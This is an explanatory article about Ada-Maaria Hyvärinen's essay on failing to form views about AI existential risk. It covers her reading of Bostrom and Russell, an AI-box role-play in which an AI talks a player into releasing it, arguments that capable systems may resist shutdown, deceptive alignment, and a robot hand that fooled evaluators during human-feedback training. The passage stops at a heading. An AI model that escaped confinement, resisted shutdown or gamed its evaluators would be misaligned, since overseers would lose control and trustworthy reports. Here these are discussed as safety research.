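# Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's "How I failed to form views on AI safety"

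## Who is Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, and why did she set out to form a view on AI risk?

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen is a Finnish data scientist who volunteers for EA Finland, the national organisation of the effective altruism (EA) movement. On 17 April 2022 she published *How I failed to form views on AI safety* on the EA Forum, where members of the movement post and discuss essays. The post is a memoir that takes about forty minutes to read. It describes how she tried on and off for several years to decide whether advanced artificial intelligence threatens human survival, and ended up without a coherent opinion. She tells readers looking for new arguments to read something else. She says she wrote it to help people understand others in her position, and she thought it might be useful to organisers who want to know how newcomers react to the subject.

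One evening in 2022, three people met at a local EA career club to talk about work and ended up debating mesa-optimizers, a term for trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Hyvärinen asked why anyone believed safe AI was possible at all. A friend took her to mean that AI would destroy humanity within decades and nobody could stop it. She didn't think that, but she couldn't say what her view was, so she started writing to work it out.

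The post took first place among 53 entries in a contest for people who build EA groups. The call for entries, *Community Builder Writing Contest*, offered $3,000 for first place, paid by the EA Infrastructure Fund, and asked for good reasoning, truth-seeking and attention to impact. Forum votes did not count. The organiser, Akash, announced the winners on 25 November 2022 without giving reasons for the ranking. In *Round 1 winners of the community builder writing contest*, published five days after Hyvärinen's post, Akash expressed interest in seeing more attempts at forming "inside views", meaning opinions that people have reasoned out for themselves. Hyvärinen's careful record of such an attempt going wrong may have appealed to the judges for that reason, though this is a guess.

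Hyvärinen says she had met few people who work in AI safety, the research and other work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. She knew the field from her local group, online reading, one virtual EA conference and an introductory course. She uses "AI safety enthusiasts" mostly for EA members who think the subject is very important and may want a career in it. She warns that she translated most of the conversations freely from Finnish, and that the others involved may remember them differently.

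### Effective altruism and the case for worrying about AI

*What is effective altruism?*, the movement's own introduction, describes a project to find the best ways of helping others and put them into practice, partly a research field and partly a community. It starts from the claim that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. People who accept this tend to compare problems as well as charities. An existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, ranks high because the loss would affect everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. Many members add that few people outside the movement work on the risk from AI, so one more person could make a real difference. Other members give mainly to global health. Hyvärinen started donating through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, before she became interested in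 existential risk.

A commenter under *How I failed to form views on AI safety* laid out the case for AI risk in four steps. People will probably build increasingly powerful AI systems to solve important problems. More powerful systems can change more in the world, which is why people build them. As the systems become more powerful, it gets harder to ensure that they do what people want once they are in use. So there is some chance that a powerful system does things nobody wanted.

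The commenter thought the third step needed the most defence and gave two reasons for it. First, training an AI amounts to searching through possible programs for one whose outputs pass some test of quality. Anyone can check whether a program has labelled a picture of an animal correctly, but checking whether a proposed drug cures a disease is far harder, and people will want powerful AI for the hard problems. Second, nobody can test every input, so a program may pass all its tests and still fail on an untested one, and the more powerful the program, the more damage one bad output can do.

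These four steps lead to accidents, possibly bad ones. For them to lead to an existential risk, people must also be unable to correct the system afterwards. The usual reasoning is that a system cannot reach its goal, whatever the goal is, if it is switched off, so a system good enough at planning may act to prevent that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The title refers to an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, which Bostrom argued would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its aims. One can accept the commenter's steps without accepting this last one, for example by expecting engineers to find and fix the failures as they appear. Hyvärinen held roughly this view in 2019.

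### From a role-playing game to a library book

She had first encountered the idea in a role-playing game at a convention in 2016, when she was a 25-year-old computer science student. She played a terminally ill teenage hacker whose group had made contact with a superintelligent AI over a chat channel. The player acting as the AI had no cure to offer, but promised to look for one and to remember her forever. Hyvärinen's character typed the command that set the AI free, which ended the game.

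The organisers then explained that they had borrowed the plot from a real thought experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set it up in 2002 as a test in which one person plays an AI that can communicate only by text and tries to persuade another person to release it. Hyvärinen liked the game but thought the experiment rather useless. It was meant to show that a box might not hold a superintelligent AI, and she could not see why anyone would expect it to. This did not worry her, because she did not think anyone would ever have to deal with such an AI.

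Her studies gave her no reason to change her mind. She took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then a master's in computer science, on a track that combined algorithms with machine learning (ML), which means building programs by fitting statistical models to data. She chose the track for the algorithms and found ML messy, but she came to like its uses in language processing, which later became her speciality. In 2017 she trained her first word embedding, a model that turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. It worked in Finnish, her mother tongue, and she recalls that it was as if this simple model understood the language. She had also written a chat program that imitated her boyfriend by picking random phrases from a fixed list. It ignored whatever she typed, but using it still felt almost like talking to him.

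With that experience, she found it easy to understand why people who did not program might fear AI, and to think they were mistaken. Her professors, whom she liked and respected, taught that the real dangers were human bias learned from data, the use of AI in weapons and surveillance, and job losses. Talk of doomsday mostly amused her, but one newspaper piece annoyed her. In it, an astronomer put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at "0–10%", while giving a single figure of 0.01% for synthetic biology. She had a mathematics degree, and thought a range that wide, including zero, hardly counted as an estimate.

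In 2018 she finished her thesis and started work as an AI developer at a large consulting company. The same year a friend revived the university's EA club, and she joined partly to keep seeing her university friends. Nearly all the members had studied computer science, yet the first two people to raise AI risk with her had philosophy backgrounds. She spent a lunch hour explaining to one how machine learning works. The other asked her in 2019 whether she had read *Superintelligence* and recommended the papers of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

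A search for Christiano's name led Hyvärinen to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote. The paper describes five ways an ML system can cause accidents, using an imaginary cleaning robot as the example. The robot may knock over a vase to take the quickest route. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. It may need more human feedback than anyone has time to give. While learning, it may try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Hyvärinen could not see why anyone would write a paper about this. It looked to her like a list of good working habits, and she assumed industry would solve these problems anyway because it needed to. She saw no mathematics in it, so she classed it as philosophy.

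She was partly unfair to the paper. Its authors were ML researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and it does contain some formal material. It also shows that the obvious remedies fail in ways that good habits would not catch. Suppose the designers penalise the robot according to how far the room's present state is from its starting state. The robot will leave the vase alone, but it will also resist changes that people make.

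Her puzzlement was still reasonable. She had asked why some people believed in AI risk, and Amodei and colleagues deliberately set that question aside. They write that nobody needs extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents to discuss accidents productively, and that such scenarios can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. That was a sensible way to win over ML researchers in 2016, but it didn't tell her how anyone gets from worrying about a clumsy robot to worrying about human extinction.

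She also borrowed *Superintelligence* but soon gave up. It was summer, the book bored her, and she was reading it only to argue better with someone she did not know very well. At the next meetup she announced that AI misuse, such as military drones, was already dangerous enough, so she would worry about that instead of the futuristic material. Nobody objected. Looking back, she points out that she then did nothing about misuse either, and that the danger of misuse does not rule out other dangers.

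### Three reasons for not having a view

Over the next two years, Hyvärinen gave herself a series of reasons for not making up her mind, which she calls avoidance strategies. The first was ignorance. The people who worried about AI had read a book that she had not finished, so she told them she did not know enough to have an opinion. She was never comfortable with this excuse, because she could obviously read more. She later decided that she had pleaded ignorance on purpose, so that she could agree with most of what EA said without admitting that this one part seemed wrong to her. Because she values truthfulness, she could not keep using the excuse in good conscience once she saw why she was using it.

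Her next excuse was that she was not good enough to work on the problem, whether or not it mattered. She drew this from the career advice of 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation. Its career stories featured exceptional people, and some of its advice aimed to get only 10 to 20 people worldwide into a given field. Hyvärinen reckoned that the site must be trying to change perhaps 500 careers, and that hers could hardly be among the 500 most important on Earth. A podcast episode then convinced her, because she understood it to mean that AI safety required a doctorate in machine learning from a particular group at a particular top university. She felt a little sad, and relieved. A computer science student in her club had taken the same passage to mean that motivated people did not need a doctorate.

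A theory she had worked out about the word "AI" supported both excuses. At work, "AI" meant something useful but limited, which needed suitable data and did nothing until somebody connected it to other systems. In EA writing, it meant something powerful and dangerous, and the only limit anyone discussed was the amount of computation. Hyvärinen concluded that the word had split into two concepts with a common origin, "AI (work)" and "AI (EA)". By this reasoning, she had learned nothing about the second from her job, so she could not rule out that it was dangerous, and she had no special skill to offer the people working on it.

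The theory does describe something real about how the two groups talked. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already counted against it, since the paper discussed the sort of system she trained at work and its results were meant to matter for more powerful ones. An advertisement finally changed her mind. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) invited about 20 "technically talented effective altruists" to three weeks of training, all expenses paid. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, the two organisations behind the bootcamp, planned for participants to spend the first week on PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit for ML, and then rebuild and train language models. This sounded to Hyvärinen a lot like her daily work. She wondered whether the real purpose was to find people who could learn a whole degree in three weeks, but the organisers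 evidently thought that PyTorch had something to do with AI safety, so the two meanings could not be entirely separate.

Her excuse about talent weakened at about the same time. People around her had formed opinions on AI safety firm enough to build careers on, and she could see that they were not much cleverer or better at mathematics than she was. It no longer seemed reasonable to think she couldn't understand the subject if she spent some time on it.

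Her remaining thought was that other things mattered more. She had by then accepted that misuse was no argument against other dangers from AI, so she turned to other existential risks. Engineered or escaped diseases seemed much more likely to her than rogue AI, because pandemics clearly happen and she doubted that every laboratory put safety first. But she was not a biologist, and she noticed that she seemed to find existential risks likely only where she had no expertise. She wondered whether some virologists privately doubted the danger from disease, as she did the danger from AI. She even wondered whether everyone who believed in such risks believed only in the ones they did not understand. She now calls that idea clearly wrong, though she still suspects that some beginners pick a risk for its atmosphere.

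Hyvärinen concluded from this that if she wanted to understand any existential risk properly, AI was the one where she had a head start. After she published the post, a commenter assured her that EA would welcome her whatever she thought about AI. She replied that she was not ready to give up, because AI was still her best chance of understanding any existential risk in detail, and that understanding would help her judge other causes too.

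### Other people's opinions

By 2021 Hyvärinen was helping to run EA Finland and had started to feel responsible for what it told people. AI came up often, and she noticed that many members said they were not qualified to judge, and that some relied on her opinion instead. One, who had no technical background, found it interesting that someone who worked in AI was so sceptical. Another took AI risk less seriously because Hyvärinen, who knew about AI, did not seem to think it was important, even though a mutual friend who also knew about AI thought it was extremely important. Hyvärinen had no settled view, but she had talked about her doubts, and people were treating what she calls her "hesitant rambling" as an expert's opinion.

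Then a friend outside the movement, an algorithms researcher, asked her for EA books and read everything on her list. He found *Superintelligence* a bit nuts. He thought better of Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible*, another book about AI risk. But he could not explain why Russell was worried when the machine learning professor at their university was not, and he decided to stay out of the debate.

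EA members who went into AI safety faced similar pressure. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda recalls being told as a newcomer to think the question through independently, and almost giving up on joining the field because this was so stressful. Hyvärinen was not trying to join the field, but she had a degree in machine learning and had worked in it professionally for several years, so even with her impostor syndrome she could no longer believe that she knew nothing about AI.

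So in 2021 she decided to read about AI risk until she understood why so many people in EA were worried. She thought the reading might convince her or help her find the specific point on which she disagreed with them. She did not want to drive anyone away from AI safety if it turned out to be important. And if it was important but the people working on it were making mistakes, she thought she might be able to spot some of them and help.

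## What did she read, and why did it not persuade her?

### Superintelligence

Hyvärinen began with *Superintelligence*, which she had given up on two years earlier. This time she finished it, and she told a small EA group chat that some of it was so weird that she now took AI risk "way less seriously" (her translation).

The passage that bothered her most describes a fallback plan that Bostrom calls the Hail Mary, after the desperate long pass in American football. If nobody works out how to give an AI human values, its designers might tell it to adopt the values of superintelligences that aliens have built elsewhere in a multiverse. They would hope that those values were closer to ours than the values of an AI built at random. As Hyvärinen understood it, one version of the plan involved simulating all of physics to estimate what the alien AIs would want. Bostrom called that version less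 ideal but "more easily implementable", and she did not think it sounded very implementable. A commenter who had accepted the book's arguments almost at once doubted that she had read this correctly. The commenter thought Bostrom meant the AI to reason about hypothetical cases without running any simulation, but still found the idea weird.

Bostrom also discusses using lie detection to stop people from secretly developing AI. Hyvärinen could follow this only because she already knew his "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might make it so easy to devastate civilisation that only very intrusive policing could prevent it. Her friend the algorithms researcher had singled out the same passage. She was also surprised by an argument that people who care only about those already alive should want AI sooner, despite the danger, because everyone now alive will die anyway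 without an AI that can make them immortal.

The book's main argument does not depend on any of this. A reader can believe that a superintelligence would be hard to control without having a view on aliens. But Hyvärinen treated the strange passages as evidence about Bostrom's judgement, which seems fair, since he asks readers to trust it on many things they cannot check. She writes that these passages made it hard to take even the more sensible parts seriously. The technical parts did not help, since they referred to variables that Bostrom had not defined.

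She did credit him with explaining why the first solutions people think of are harder to carry out than they look. After the book, she thought that AI risk was not a real problem but that thinking about solutions could be fun. She liked the idea of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, because she knew the mathematics of combining many people's preferences soon leads to uncomfortable results. Then a friend told her that Yudkowsky no longer believed in it, and she dropped it.

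She found one sentence on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, more convincing than the whole book. In it, the institute asked readers to consider that the future of civilisation may depend on people writing code that works correctly the first time they deploy it. This may have convinced her because she wrote code for a living. Three other people with her background, however, later told her that the book had influenced them deeply.

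### Human Compatible

She liked Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* much more. Russell tied the risk to existing technology such as recommendation engines, the programs that choose what people see online. He pointed out that people already use computers so much that a powerful AI on the internet could manipulate them fairly easily. The AGI he described (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do) was not godlike and might be a group of human-level systems that became powerful together by sharing information much faster than people can. He showed little interest in colonising space or in machine consciousness, gave no enormous numbers and tried not to sound scary. Hyvärinen also liked that the equations "were actually math", that he cited many different sources and that readers needed no background in technology or ethics.

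Russell also explained what today's systems lack, and why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would not automatically supply it. This may have made the problem seem less urgent to Hyvärinen. She came away thinking that AI safety was "not some random nonsense" and that people could approach it in meaningful ways, but it still seemed very far from relevant to any method she knew, because so many advances would have to come first.

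Russell proposes replacing the fixed objective that designers usually give an AI system with an assistance game. In an assistance game, the system's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and has to learn them from what the person does. The system has a reason to accept being switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it was doing something unwanted. Hyvärinen picked up on a difficulty that Russell himself discusses, which is that this approach depends on understanding people, and that is hard for AI systems.

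Richard Ngo was one of the first people to reply to her post. *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) introduces him as an OpenAI researcher and former DeepMind research engineer who designed AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), the course Hyvärinen took after reading the two books. Ngo also found neither book very persuasive. He thought Bostrom wrote too little about machine learning to support such large claims. He thought Russell answered bad objections well but spent only a couple of pages on the core of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

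Specialists disagreed sharply about the book Hyvärinen preferred. Ngo also thought assistance games much less promising than Russell did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of the book, suggested that this was because Ngo expected neural networks to lead to AGI and Russell did not. Shah wrote that if he shared Russell's expectation, he would choose assistance games over any other existing research programme. Oliver Habryka, who had co-written the bootcamp advertisement that interested Hyvärinen, saw a more basic problem. The AI needs a rule for revising its beliefs about human values when it sees what people do, and Habryka thought that 99% of the problem lay in that rule, which the theory mostly ignores. Shah answered that the rocket equation also left most of the work of reaching the Moon undone, and people were still right to be excited about it. Ngo replied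 that assistance games did less than 5% of the conceptual work of solving alignment, probably less than 1%, while the rocket equation did significantly more than 5% for reaching the Moon. Shah then conceded that Ngo's main objection did not depend on neural networks, and put the chance that it would doom the whole approach at about 50%.

Ngo told Hyvärinen that the field had explained the problem badly, especially to people who work in machine learning, and that he had designed AGISF out of frustration at this. His default guess was that she remained unconvinced largely because she applied an unusually high level of rigour. Another commenter found this plausible, having met other people who had thought hard about AI risk and were still unconvinced. Her complaints about undefined variables fit this charitable explanation, but she also admits that she tended to sort the course readings into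 "trivially true" and "irrelevant, not how anything works", which she did not consider useful.

### Links, assumptions and loose terms

Hyvärinen also read a lot of blog posts, mostly because friends sent them to her. When she and a friend disagreed, the friend would send a link that supposedly made the point better, and she would read it and still disagree. The posts rarely addressed what confused her. If she said she had already read one, the friend might give up and say that people are allowed to have different views. She would have preferred to hear why the friend found it convincing. She guessed that some people sent links to save time and others because they were afraid of saying something wrong.

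One commenter apologised for being "another frustrating person sending you links" and linked to his own post, which made the case from empirical examples. She answered that links annoyed her much less when the sender had written the text. She had read the post but didn't know whether to comment on particular passages or describe how it had influenced her. It had mostly left her unmoved, since she had seen most of the numbers before. He asked her to tell him what was wrong with it, and both were willing to talk on a call.

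When people did explain things in their own words, she often could not tell what they were assuming. She wanted to know how accurate a hypothetical system would have to be, or where its training data would come from, which are ordinary questions in her job. Bostrom's scenarios gave her less trouble because she could assume that everything in them was technically possible. She found it harder to connect ideas from AI safety with existing methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

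Learning the vocabulary did not clear this up. As she learned more terms, she noticed more often that people explained them quite differently from how she had understood them. When she asked about a term, some realised they were not sure what it referred to.

She also disliked anthropomorphic language, which describes a program as if it wanted, believed or intended things. She says this was partly a matter of taste. She felt empathy for her robot vacuum cleaner and apologised to her own scripts, so she constantly had to remind herself that they were not human. Others in her EA group had similar complaints, and one objected to an article that described an AI's "belief" and a value that "motivated" it. The commenter who set out the four-step case for AI risk had got used to translating such phrases into plainer ones while reading. The commenter thought that asking how to check whether an AI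 "secretly wants to kill you" was shorthand for something real, but that the phrasing was less precise and sounded weird.

### The robot hand

Her best example of the problem came from AGISF. A passage on training AI systems with human feedback cited a 2017 experiment as a case of "an agent learning to deceive the human evaluator" (an agent is a program that chooses actions). Hyvärinen thought "human evaluators being bad at labeling images" was a better description. She cared about the wording because safety researchers also talk about deceptive alignment, in which a system deliberately behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A student who reads that an agent learned to deceive people may conclude that someone has already observed deceptive alignment.

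*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method for tasks, such as a backflip, that people can recognise but cannot easily define. The agent starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to score clips in a way that accounts for these choices. If two clips have total scores of R1 and R2, the predicted probability that the person picks the first is e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Meanwhile, the agent trains to get the highest predicted score. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another.

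The supposed deception comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the same work, not from that paper. A robot was supposed to grasp objects while evaluators watched it through a camera. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth.

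Hyvärinen's description fits this well. The method does not require the agent to know that an evaluator exists. If people cannot tell a fake grasp from a real one, they will pick each about half the time, and the predictor can match those choices only by giving both the same score. Training then rewards the fake grasp as much as the real one, and the fake is probably easier to learn. The researchers fixed the problem by helping people see better, which also supports her description.

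Still, "bad at labeling" leaves out what worries safety researchers. An image model ordinarily has no influence on which of its training photographs are mislabeled, but this agent produced the clips that people judged, and training strengthened whatever scored well. Such a process tends to find situations in which the judges make mistakes, and a more capable agent might find more of them, even without any intent to deceive.

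A flaw in the scoring can have the same effect even when the judge makes no mistakes. In some tests, Christiano and colleagues used an automatic judge that always chose the clip with the higher true score. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the goal. An agent playing the video game Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the ball going back and forth endlessly.

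Ngo accepted Hyvärinen's point and rewrote the passage to say that deliberate deception was probably beyond current agents, and that the agent had learned "behaviour which misled the human evaluator". He kept the warning that this kind of training rewards "manipulative or deceptive actions". He also told her he was working on simpler material. It would drop the term "mesa-optimisers", which had confused everyone at her career club, and would separate deliberate deception from behaviour that training reinforces because it leads people to make mistakes.

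Hyvärinen had liked an earlier report by Ngo, *AGI safety from first principles*, but she would have been reluctant to discuss it with her colleagues and wanted something closer to current technology. Four months after her post, Ngo published *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), a short introduction for people who already know machine learning. This was probably the simpler material, or part of it. It explains the problem by following an imaginary AGI through its training. The robot hand appears again in a later version as an example of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted), according to Matuschak's study notes, *Ngo et al. The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2023)*.

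The course was also still running in early 2023. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* describes it as an eight-week programme of about 30 hours, offered by BlueDot, an organisation that had grown out of EA Cambridge.

### What other machine learning researchers made of such texts

Hyvärinen is only one reader, but there is some evidence on how others with technical backgrounds respond. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates (2022) reports a pilot study with Collin Burns. They contacted randomly selected authors from three major machine learning conferences and had about 28 of them read or watch eight fairly short introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

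Participants most liked *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Next came a talk by Gates about what AI researchers think of the risks, and an essay by Sam Bowman for researchers in language processing. A short 2014 piece by Russell ranked in the middle. Ajeya Cotra's essay and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk ranked last, although Gates notes that people in EA tend to like both. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Hyvärinen had preferred Russell to Bostrom for much the same reasons.

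But someone can like a text without changing their mind. Hyvärinen, for example, found *Human Compatible* credible and still did not think the problem was close. In the discussion under *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one commenter pointed out that Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment, so a typical researcher could enjoy his posts and carry on as before. Gates agreed that the materials differed in content as well as presentation, and said that the study had no data on what people thought afterwards. Gates was especially interested in how Ngo's introduction would do with this audience, but thought it had come out too late for the pilot.

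Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did measure changes of mind. The survey had 111 respondents, mostly academic AI researchers, and about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random:

- Russell's 2014 piece
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- an older warning by Bill Joy about several technologies
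- a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk, for comparison.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. They found Russell the most convincing, but their opinions shifted only slightly towards concern, too little for Field to conclude that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the excerpts took less than five minutes to read, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But it gives no reason to think that Hyvärinen had merely picked the wrong book.

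Field suspects that many sceptics do not know the research well enough to disagree with it. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

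These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to learn the terms, and about 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers. Unfamiliarity may well explain some scepticism, but it does not explain Hyvärinen's, because she read both books, took the course and learned the vocabulary without being convinced.

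## What did she think about the risk, and how have her views fared?

Despite its title, *How I failed to form views on AI safety* contains several views about AI risk. Hyvärinen hedged most of them and listed some under a heading about what she "might" think, but she gave reasons and numbers when commenters pressed her.

### The views she held

She was most confident that safe AI would be hard to build. She had read good answers to the usual arguments that the problem would be easy, and as a pessimist she found those answers easy to accept. She reasoned that if building a powerful AI is difficult, building one that is also safe should be even harder. This almost follows by logic, since every safe AGI is an AGI, so building a safe one can't be easier than building AGI in general. She also drew on her job, where she found it hard to get even narrow models, which do a single task, to do what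 she wanted. She wrote that she probably wouldn't board a spaceship steered by a machine learning system, because she had no idea how anyone could prove that the system was doing what it should. Steering a spaceship seemed much easier to her than carrying out "what humans want", which people themselves find hard to define.

She even wondered why AI safety researchers thought safe AI was possible. She accepted that one could assume it was possible in theory until somebody proved that the properties of a safe system contradict each other. But she noted that in machine learning, the best result in practice is often worse than the theoretical best.

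She also rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would pick up human values along the way. Her university's most popular online course taught something like this, using the example of a superintelligent system that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole planet into a paper clip factory. According to the course, a system clever enough to defeat the people trying to stop it would presumably also realise that they had not meant this. Hyvärinen wrote that she would once have let the passage go, but could now explain what was wrong with it. Being very good at optimising for one thing does not "magically" give a system human values. A system can know what people want without having that as its goal, just as a tax adviser may know exactly what a law is for and still look for loopholes. Hyvärinen planned to ask the professor in charge why the course included the passage.

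She was "fairly sure" that deep learning alone would not produce AGI. She called this a gut feeling and said she had it before finding the same opinion in Russell's book. A commenter asked how sure she was, and suggested that deep learning might produce AGI if combined with other existing techniques, such as memory, automatically generated tasks and self-play, in which a system practises against itself. She was still fairly sure. In language processing, her own speciality, she did not expect combining models to make the result better or more general.

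Finally, she thought the field was too narrow. It made sense to her that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous, if one was possible, but she wanted people to look at other dangers from present and future systems too. She thought some already did, but the field was so messy that she could not tell what each piece of work was about. She also wanted somebody to write down what AI systems could not do if they fell short of superintelligence and could not, for example, simulate all of physics. Two commenters liked this idea, and one of them, colin, thought a proof of such limits would show people which dangers they could stop worrying about.

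### Pessimistic about safety, less so about the risk

One commenter thought these views implied more alarm than she expressed. The commenter argued that if safe AI is very hard or impossible, the risk must be quite high, which would make AI safety very important but unfortunately intractable. Her friend at the career club had drawn much the same conclusion when she asked whether safe AI was possible. She told the commenter that she considered safety hard but was not certain it was impossible. She added that the danger also depended on how much power people gave AI systems, and that some of the harm might come from misuse.

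Her answer leaves out what was probably the main reason, her doubt that anybody would build AGI. When colin summarised her as believing that humans would one day create AGI, she replied that she was pessimistic about humans ever creating it, and especially about their creating a safe one. She did think that relying heavily on powerful but unsafe systems could be an existential risk, whether or not they used AI. She therefore found it easier to see the point of AI governance, the work on rules and institutions for AI, than of technical research. Governance might stop people from relying on an unsafe system even if nobody knows how to make it safe.

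She estimated the risk in an exchange with Otto Barten, a commenter she had met at an EA conference. The Forum collects her comments, with some of his replies, in *All of Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's Comments + Replies*. Barten was convinced of the risk and liked to calculate it by multiplying three probabilities: that people build AGI within 100 years, that AGI then leads to superintelligence, and that superintelligence then destroys humanity. He warned that his own figures were not based on much. Hyvärinen did not enjoy giving estimates, but she agreed to try so that she could check later whether she had changed her mind.

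| | AGI within 100 years | AGI leads to superintelligence | Superintelligence destroys humanity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barten | 50% | 70% | 40% | 14% |
| Hyvärinen | 1% | 99% | 80% | about 0.8% |
| Barten's figure for AGI, Hyvärinen's for the rest | 50% | 99% | 80% | about 40% |

Barten's total risk estimate is almost 18 times hers, yet she was more pessimistic about everything after AGI. If she had accepted his 50% for AGI and kept her other figures, her total would have been nearly three times his. So they disagreed much more about whether AGI was coming than about whether it would be safe.

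The 40% figure is probably too high even on her own assumptions. She gave 99% for superintelligence because she had in mind a modest kind, Russell's group of cooperating AGIs. She would have given a much lower figure for the kind Bostrom describes. Her 80% for the destruction of humanity was a spontaneous guess, and she said the probability was hard to estimate without knowing what kind of superintelligence it was. A modest kind might well be less dangerous than 80% implies.

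The 0.8% also excludes existential risk from AI systems that are not general, because Barten's formula leaves them out. She told him that AGI was not necessarily the most important part of existential risk from AI, since powerful narrow systems could be a significant risk too. She later pointed out that the risk from narrow systems was a reason to take AI risk more seriously, because somebody is more likely to build either an advanced narrow system or an advanced general one than to build a general one specifically.

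### The argument over 1%

She knew that 1% was lower than AI researchers' usual estimates. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, cited in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a more demanding standard than AGI, and the forecast covers less than a quarter of the time she allowed.

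Barten asked whether she thought AGI was impossible or just far away. She did not think it was certainly impossible, and expected it to become more likely over a longer period, but she was very pessimistic about anything like current methods. He answered that computing power seemed relatively close to sufficient, that the missing part was the right algorithms, and that nobody knew when someone would find them. He thought it overconfident to be 99% certain that the thousands of people looking would all fail for a century.

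Hyvärinen said that algorithms were not the only obstacle, and as a data scientist she thought first of training data. Elsewhere in the post she wrote that a model cannot learn patterns missing from its training data, but she stressed that it can do things it has seen no direct example of.

Her example was an automatic doctor that examines and diagnoses patients. Patients could photograph themselves or take their own temperature, but a doctor may also need to feel whether a joint moves normally, and hardly anyone records what that feels like. Collecting this data might require doctors to wear gloves that track their hands during examinations, and somebody would have to store the measurements with the doctor's interpretation. Online shops collect data on what people buy as a by-product of selling it, but nobody collects data on joints that way. Much of the data that people do collect is disorganised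 and hard to label afterwards.

Barten pointed out that human doctors, by contrast, first acquire general intelligence, somehow, and then need only a few examples to learn a specific task. An AGI might do the same. It could film healthy joints, record the sound they make, search for existing data online or, if necessary, send a robot to touch one. He conceded that the AI of 2022 could not do this, because it could not really understand questions or plan.

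He was right about the example. The automatic doctor shows why it is expensive to build a separate system for every task, but an AGI by definition doesn't need separate systems. Hyvärinen agreed that general intelligence could make up for missing data. She then made a better argument, that the general intelligence has to come from somewhere. Her gut feeling was that no amount of a single type of data, such as text, could produce it. But she immediately noted that self-driving cars already combined several types, so this was not a firm limit either.

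Barten had doubts about text as well. He recalled that somebody had tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, by asking it to leave every odd line of its answer empty, and it failed. But OpenAI argued that its models kept improving as they grew, with no sign of a limit, and it bothered him that nobody could rule out reaching AGI this way. He thought someone managing a risk could not dismiss the possibility just because it seemed unlikely.

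Colin gave a different argument for AGI. If intelligence is a matter of computation, it does not depend on being made of brain cells. Companies will keep trying to build more powerful AI because it is valuable, and computers will keep getting faster. So if everything else fails, people will eventually be able to simulate a human brain, and a complete simulation would be an AGI. Colin did not claim that this would happen soon or be the best method. The argument is a decent answer to someone who doubts that AGI is possible at all. It is weaker against an estimate for the next 100 years, because simulating a brain requires measuring a real one in sufficient detail as well as having a fast computer, and that measurement is itself a problem of missing data.

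The exchange with Barten ended without agreement. When Hyvärinen returned to it after a pause, she said her opinions kept changing, which made it hard to write coherent replies, though she thought this was probably good for her. She still believed that a fixed collection of text was not enough. But she thought a model trained on text might then learn which things in the world its words referred to by talking with people, perhaps without needing many examples. She worried that this made the model sound too human.

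### A newcomer's 10%

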